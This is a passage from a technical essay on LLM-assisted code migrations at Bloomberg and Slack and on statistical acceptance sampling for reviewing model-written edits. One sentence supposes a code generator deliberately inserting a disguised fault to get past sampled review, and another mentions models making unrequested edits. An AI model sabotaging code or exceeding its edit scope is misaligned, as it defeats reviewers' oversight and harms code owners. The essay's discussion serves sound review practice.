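A model can fill in the blanks of a fixed template instead of writing either the edits or the script. Bloomberg used this design for one of the two large migrations described in *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

That campaign moved C++ projects from an in-house build system to CMake, a widely used one, and had about 6,700 candidate repositories. The model reads the old build file and lists details such as source files, libraries and compiler options in a structured data format. A program checks the structure of this list, and fixed templates, rather than the model, turn it into the new build file. The pipeline then builds the project and runs its unit tests. If a check fails, the model gets the errors and tries again, up to three times. A wrong build file can come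 only from a mistake in the list or a bug in a template, and fixing a template bug corrects it for every repository that uses the template. One group of projects already followed such a strict company standard that Bloomberg converted them without a model.

In the other campaign, the model wrote the migration itself. Bloomberg wanted to move about 1,900 Python repositories to a packaging system in which each program declares and bundles its own dependencies. The candidates fell into 18 categories, from bare scripts to mixtures of Python and C++, and were too varied for templates to cover. The pipeline gave the model detailed instructions and records of which modules each program loaded in production.

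Bloomberg opened the pull requests by 30 April 2026 and counted the outcomes two months later:

| | C++ builds: model extracts, templates write | Python packaging: model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 698 (34.2%) | 31 (10.5%) |
| Rejected | 165 (8.1%) | 64 (21.8%) |
| No decision | 1,176 (57.7%) | 199 (67.7%) |

Owners made no decision on most pull requests, which Corchero and colleagues attribute largely to the low priority of both migrations. When owners did decide, they merged 81% of the C++ pull requests and 33% of the Python ones.

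The C++ pipeline catches most mistakes early. If the model leaves out a library, the build usually fails, and the model can correct the list within minutes, before any owner is involved. The Python pipeline's checks are weaker. For example, a program that imports `PIL` needs a package called `pillow`. If the model declares the wrong package, the program still builds and passes the pipeline's checks, and the error appears only when the owners deploy and run it. The migration then has to start again, so owners who know this have good reason to wait or refuse.

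The templates probably helped, but we can't tell how much from the figures. The compiler would have caught many bad build files even if the model had written them directly. The C++ projects were also much more alike, so a fix for one usually helped others. The C++ campaign started earlier, a part-time engineer supported its reviews, and owners may consider build changes less risky. It had better results despite mostly using Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the Python campaign mostly used the newer Claude Opus 4.6. Bloomberg could have measured the templates' effect by having the model write the build file directly for a random half of the C++ projects, with the same checks.

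The Python pull requests were also more useful than their merge rates suggest. Owners rejected them in 51 repositories, but in 34 of those they later did the migration themselves, and 14 reused most of the model's work. One developer found a pull request very useful but complained that it had broken some unit tests. The pipeline could have run those tests first.

A design like the C++ one could also help where a codemod lacks a single fact. Google's time-type tools skipped ambiguous variables such as `deadline_seconds` (section 2). A model could read the surrounding code and answer "length of time", "moment in time" or "unclear", and the existing tools would write the edit. The model might still answer wrongly, but it couldn't make unrelated edits, such as renaming a variable or adding a comment.

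### A script for the bulk, a model for the rest

For most large changes, the best arrangement is a script that converts the ordinary cases and lists the others, which a model then edits and a person reads. In the `sleep` codemod, the main method would have three outcomes:

```python
def leave_Call(self, original_node, updated_node):
    if not m.matches(updated_node, ANY_SLEEP_CALL):
        return updated_node
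    if not m.matches(updated_node, SIMPLE_SLEEP_CALL):
        self.left_over.append(self.position(original_node))
        return updated_node
    return convert(updated_node)
```

The method ignores unrelated calls. It converts a `sleep` call if its only argument is a number or name. Otherwise, it leaves the call unchanged and records its file and line. The script can stay short because it doesn't have to handle every case, and its author doesn't have to guess about unusual ones.

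The author commits the script's edits first, and CI re-runs the script to confirm them. The model then edits the listed calls in a separate commit, and CI rejects that commit if it changes any line not on the list. This prevents the unrequested refactoring described in section 9. A person reads the whole second commit, which contains 200 edits for the `sleep` change. These would take longer to check than ordinary edits, perhaps two minutes each, or about seven hours in total.

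Slack tried an early version of this design when it moved more than 15,000 tests between the same two libraries as Airbnb. Slack's *Balancing Old Tricks with New Feats* reports that, in a set of chosen files, a codemod alone converted 45% of the code and Claude 2.1 alone converted between 40% and 60%. In the combined version, the codemod converted the simple cases and left comments with suggestions beside the others. The model then received this partly converted file along with the web page that each test produced. The combined version converted 80% of the code.

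That figure comes from a manual assessment of only nine files. In a larger sample of 338 files, about 500 of 2,300 converted test cases (22%) ran and passed, though some of the others may have needed only a small repair. Developers at Slack checked the converted code before merging it. Current models would do much better alone than Claude 2.1 did, so adding a codemod would probably help less now. The codemod's edits would still be easier to review.

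The amount of reading depends on how much the script leaves over. If it left 2,000 of the 20,000 `sleep` calls instead of 200, a reviewer would need about 67 hours. In that case, the author should look for groups of similar calls and add rules for them. If a new rule takes 20 minutes to review, it saves time once it covers more than ten calls. Bloomberg made a similar choice with its Python programs. It decided that a category with about 20 or fewer repositories didn't justify its own template, and gave the owners of those repositories a generic draft to finish by hand.

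The division can also change as models improve. Bloomberg dropped some of the code that prepared information for older models because newer ones could work it out themselves. But it never had a model check the results, since one missed error could affect hundreds of repositories.

Some migrations have almost no repetitive edits for a script to handle. In Google's move to 64-bit identifiers (section 9), for example, a script could change the declared types, but the model would still have to make most of the edits that needed judgement, and someone would have to read them.

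## Can checking a random sample replace reading every edit?

When a model has to write most of the edits in a migration, there may be far more of them than anyone can read. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who work with AI coding agents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents write. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in open-source AI projects, the share of pull requests reviewed by anyone except the author fell below 30% for people who run many agents at once.

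Those reviewers read part of the code, but nobody chose that part at random, so a good result is weak evidence about the rest. If a reviewer instead picks 300 of the 20,000 `sleep` edits at random and finds nothing wrong, they can use simple probability to calculate a limit on how many faults the other 19,700 are likely to contain.

### Acceptance sampling

Factories have inspected random samples instead of every item for about a century. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed the method for the Bell telephone system in the 1920s. Their 1929 paper, *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, aimed to protect the buyer from defective goods with as little inspection as possible. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military used sampling to test bullets in the Second World War because firing every bullet would have left none to ship.

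The inspector examines a random sample from a lot, which is a group of similar items made under the same conditions. If the number of defects doesn't exceed a preset limit, the inspector accepts the lot. Otherwise someone inspects every remaining item and replaces the defective ones. The sample is used to decide what happens to the lot, and NIST stresses that it isn't meant to estimate the lot's quality.

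A limit of zero defects in the sample isn't always the best choice. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, give an example with a lot of 1,000 parts, where the buyer wants at most a 10% chance of accepting a lot that is 3% defective. The inspector can examine 75 parts and allow no defects, or examine 170 and allow two. If the factory's normal output is 0.45% defective, 29% of ordinary lots fail under the first plan, and the inspector must then examine the other 925 parts. Counting those full inspections, the average is 340 parts per lot under the first plan and 205 under the second.

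### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a fraction `p` of the edits are wrong. The chance that `n` randomly chosen edits are all correct is about `(1 - p)^n`. To find the highest fault rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time, set that chance to 0.05:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05) ≈ -3
p ≈ 3 / n            (for small p, ln(1 - p) ≈ -p)
```

If a reviewer finds no faults in `n` random edits, then with 95% confidence the fault rate is below about `3/n`. Statisticians call this the rule of three and usually credit it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons use it, for samples of more than 30, when reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

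For the `sleep` change, a sample of 300 edits with no faults gives an upper limit of 1%, or about 200 faults. The table shows other sample sizes, and the limits if the reviewer recognises only 60% of the faults they look at.

| Edits read, with no fault found | Faults there could still be | If the reviewer catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 590 | 980 |
| 300 | 200 | 330 |
| 1,000 | 58 | 98 |
| 4,800 | 10 | 19 |
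| 20,000 | 0 | 3 |

Ruling out more than ten faults requires a sample of about 4,800 edits with no faults. This is fewer than the 6,000 given by the rule of three because the sample is nearly a quarter of the whole change. Reading 4,800 edits at 30 seconds each still takes 40 hours, compared with two and a half hours for 300.

These limits are worst cases, not forecasts. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such an upper limit as a cautious estimate can cause problems in later calculations, and recommends combining the sample with whatever else is known. If the team had already audited 1,000 similar edits by the same model with the same prompt and found no faults, the combined limit would be `3/1,300`, or about 46 faults in 20,000. This calculation is valid only if the earlier edits are similar enough, for the reasons given in section 8.

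### How many faults do reviewers catch?

Dodge and Romig assumed that an inspector never overlooks a defect, which may be nearly true when someone checks a metal part with a gauge. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) reports that peer reviews catch between 31% and 93% of defects, and the table uses its median of about 60%. Those figures are old and cover many kinds of review, so they are only a rough guide to how well someone would check a one-line edit.

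The rate also depends on what reviewers are looking for. In the *Less is More* (2022) experiment, 37% of the participants found one planted security hole and 53% found the other. Reviewers told to look for security problems were eight times more likely to find one. An auditor of the `sleep` edits should therefore have a written list of likely mistakes, such as a missing multiplication or a call that belongs to another library.

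There are few direct measurements for model-written code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) planted faults in four Python files and tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed them. Participants looked for up to 60% longer at complex code labelled as model-written, but the researchers deliberately didn't score whether anyone found the faults. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their inline comments fell by 22%. The study didn't count missed faults, so some of them may have correctly learned what they could trust, but a reviewer could well be less careful with the 300th edit than with the tenth.

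A model can review far more edits than a person, and tests of models report detection rates. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), AI reviewers missed more than 20% of the bugs that people had found, and did worse on less severe bugs and those that required looking beyond the changed code. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test with 47 planted defects that had got past the automated checks. Depending on the model, the reviewer caught 31 to 46 of them but also rejected 0 to 40 of 69 sound changes. The models that caught the most defects raised the most false alarms. At the highest false-alarm rate, a reviewer would flag about 11,600 of the 20,000 `sleep` edits, although one-line edits should be easier to judge than scientific code.

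A team can measure its own reviewers in the same way, by mixing deliberately broken edits into the sample without telling the reviewer which they are. A few planted faults give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. In a test in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an AI auditor found 10 of 12, and the 95% interval for its detection rate ran from 55% to 95%. Across that range, 300 clean `sleep` edits could leave from 210 to 360 faults. If a reviewer found 80 of 100 planted faults, the interval would be about 71% to 87%. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones.

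Sampling gives reviewers time to check each selected edit more carefully. Reading all 20,000 edits at 30 seconds each takes 167 hours, and a reviewer who catches 60% of 400 faults that way still misses 160. Checking a sample of 300 at five minutes each takes 25 hours, and the reviewer can run the old and new code and compare the delays.

### One cause or four hundred

Suppose the 20,000 edits contain 400 faults. A random sample of 100 edits has an 87% chance of including at least one fault (`1 - 0.98^100`). If the reviewer catches 60% of the faults they see, the chance of finding at least one is about 70%. These chances are the same whatever caused the faults.

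If all 400 faults come from missing parentheses, finding one leads to the rest (section 7). If the faults are unrelated, the sample contains about two of them on average, and repairing those leaves 398.

A small sample is an efficient way to look for bugs in a codemod's rule. When a model writes each edit separately, a sample mostly helps decide whether to accept the whole batch. If the sample fails, the author can have someone read all the edits, as Dodge and Romig would, or improve the prompt and generate them again.

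### Choosing what to read

A simple random sample consists mostly of the easiest edits. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 calls are unusual, as in section 1, and the model got ten of those wrong and everything else right. A random sample of 300 would include about three unusual calls and have a 14% chance of including any of the ten faults. If the reviewer instead read all 200 unusual calls and 100 others, the sample would be the same size and include all ten faults.

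Dodge and Romig likewise advised sampling each part of a lot separately when its quality might vary. For the `sleep` edits, a short program can do the grouping:

```python
import random, re
from collections import defaultdict

def shape(line):
    line = re.sub(r"\b(?!1000\b)\d+(?:\.\d+)?\b", "NUM", line.strip())
    return re.sub(r"\b(?!(?:sleep|sleep_ms|NUM)\b)[A-Za-z_]\w*",
                  "name", line)

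def choose(edits, per_group):
    groups = defaultdict(list)
    for before, after in edits:
        groups[shape(before), shape(after)].append((before, after))
    return [edit for group in groups.values()
            for edit in random.sample(group, min(per_group, len(group)))]
```

`shape` replaces names and numbers with placeholders, so all the edits that turn a call like `sleep(5)` into `sleep_ms(5 * 1000)` land in one group. `choose` picks the same number of edits from each group, or all of them if the group is small. If the model added a comment to one line, that edit has its own shape, so the reviewer is certain to see it. But `sleep_ms(500)` and `sleep_ms(5000)` have the same shape, so the sample can miss a conversion that is wrong by a factor of ten if the rest of its group is correct.

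Grouping also makes the results easier to interpret. Corchero and colleagues sorted Bloomberg's Python repositories into three categories. Their pipeline opened a pull request for 80% of the repositories in the simplest category, but only about 55% in the other two, which had their own templates. The 63% average across the three categories doesn't describe any of them well.

Reviewers should sample individual edits, not whole shards. Reading 12 complete shards also covers 300 edits and is more convenient, but faults often cluster in the same shard. If the 400 faults filled 16 of the 800 shards, 12 random shards would have a 22% chance of including a faulty one, while 300 edits drawn at random from all the shards would almost certainly include a fault.

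Code where a mistake would do serious harm deserves a larger share of the sample. Dodge, in a 1942 remark quoted by NIST, described varying the amount of inspection according to how much the characteristic matters and how good the quality has been. Risk scores like those Adams and colleagues describe at Meta could help set the proportions. Pull request size and similar data may not help much. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found only minor differences in such data between agents' pull requests that later needed a fix and those that didn't, and suggests that the useful signals may be in the code itself.

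After oversampling, the reviewer has to weight the groups. If the reviewer finds ten faults in 200 unusual edits and none in 300 ordinary ones, the correct estimate is ten faults among the unusual edits, now repaired, and at most about 200 among the ordinary ones. Applying the raw rate of 10 in 500 to all the edits would wrongly suggest 400 faults.

### When to stop

The reviewer should choose the stopping rule before reading any edits. Otherwise, they may stop early after a run of good edits or dismiss a single bad one as a fluke. Each plan below has at most about a 5% chance of accepting a change with 200 faults. The last two columns show what happens if the change has only 20 faults and the reviewer reads every edit after a failed sample.

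| Edits to read | Faults allowed | Chance of failing | Average number of edits read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 26% | 5,400 |
| 475 | 1 | 8% | 2,100 |
| 630 | 2 | 2% | 1,100 |
| 775 | 3 | under 1% | 900 |

As in the factory example, taking a larger sample and allowing a few faults can save a lot of reading. Dodge and Romig's double sampling can save even more. The inspector starts with a small sample, accepts the lot if the result is clearly good, rejects it if clearly bad, and takes a second sample only if the result falls in between.

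With code, the reviewer should also investigate the cause of every fault, even if the number of faults is within the limit. If the same fault occurs elsewhere, it is worth fixing everywhere. But the reviewer should still count it against the sample, because otherwise any fault could be dismissed this way, one at a time.

A change to the prompt or model requires a new random sample, since a rerun can alter edits that were right (section 9). Repeated attempts also increase the chance that a faulty version passes. Suppose each new version still has 400 faults, and the author keeps changing the prompt until a random sample of 100 edits contains none. Each version has a 13% chance of passing, so after five attempts there is about a 51% chance that at least one has passed by luck. The author should record every attempt, including failures, and use a larger sample after each attempt.

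### Rare and severe faults

Random sampling is unlikely to catch a single disastrous edit. If the model gets only the login delay from section 4 wrong, a sample of 300 edits has a 1.5% chance of including that line, and a sample of 4,800 has a 24% chance. Dodge and Romig warned that sampling may not suit characteristics of vital importance when someone can inspect every item. The worst faults in software are often a tiny minority. Boehm and Basili cite an analysis of nine large IBM products in which about 0.3% of the defects caused about 90% of the downtime. Sampling would be even less reliable if the generator inserted faults deliberately, since one fault might be enough and the generator could disguise it.

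The reviewer should therefore use the list of sensitive directories suggested in section 4, read every edit in those directories, and sample the rest. The list may be incomplete, because a shared helper function in a directory that doesn't seem sensitive may control the login page.

### Published audits

The statistics of random sampling are far better established than their use on bulk edits written by models. The closest published example is *RPG* (2025), which used models to adapt existing tests to newly generated programs. For each of two systems, 100 adapted tests were drawn at random and checked by hand, and 91 and 90 were judged correct. Most of the errors were small, such as a wrong import, but one test passed whatever the code did. Finding 91 correct in a sample of 100 is consistent with a true rate of about 84% to 95%.

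Other studies check everything in a small set. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) inspected all 212 model-written commits by hand and found that code could pass a project's tests and still be wrong. *MigrateLib* (2025) evaluated individual edits in Python library migrations, and the best of three models, all now old, got 94% of 1,996 right. That figure leaves out 914 edits in files where the model failed to answer or produced invalid code, but those failures are easy to notice. If a model got 6% of the `sleep` edits wrong, a random sample of 50 would have a 95% chance of including at least one mistake.

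Reports on production migrations don't include a comparable figure. Bloomberg's central team read its generated pull requests in batches to catch clear mistakes before owners saw them, but Corchero and colleagues don't say how many mistakes it found. Most other figures count faults that people noticed later. *Who Finishes the Job?* reports that 4.5% of merged pull requests from agents had a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for pull requests from people. *RippleGUItester* (2026) reports that 12.2% of 97,347 changes merged into Firefox introduced a bug despite tests and review, and calls this a conservative count because some bugs are never discovered.

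A random audit can also find faults that never led to an incident or a revert. Meta, for example, could draw 1,000 model-written diffs that merged without a human reviewer and have people examine each one for ten minutes. This would take about 167 hours, the same as reading the `sleep` change once.
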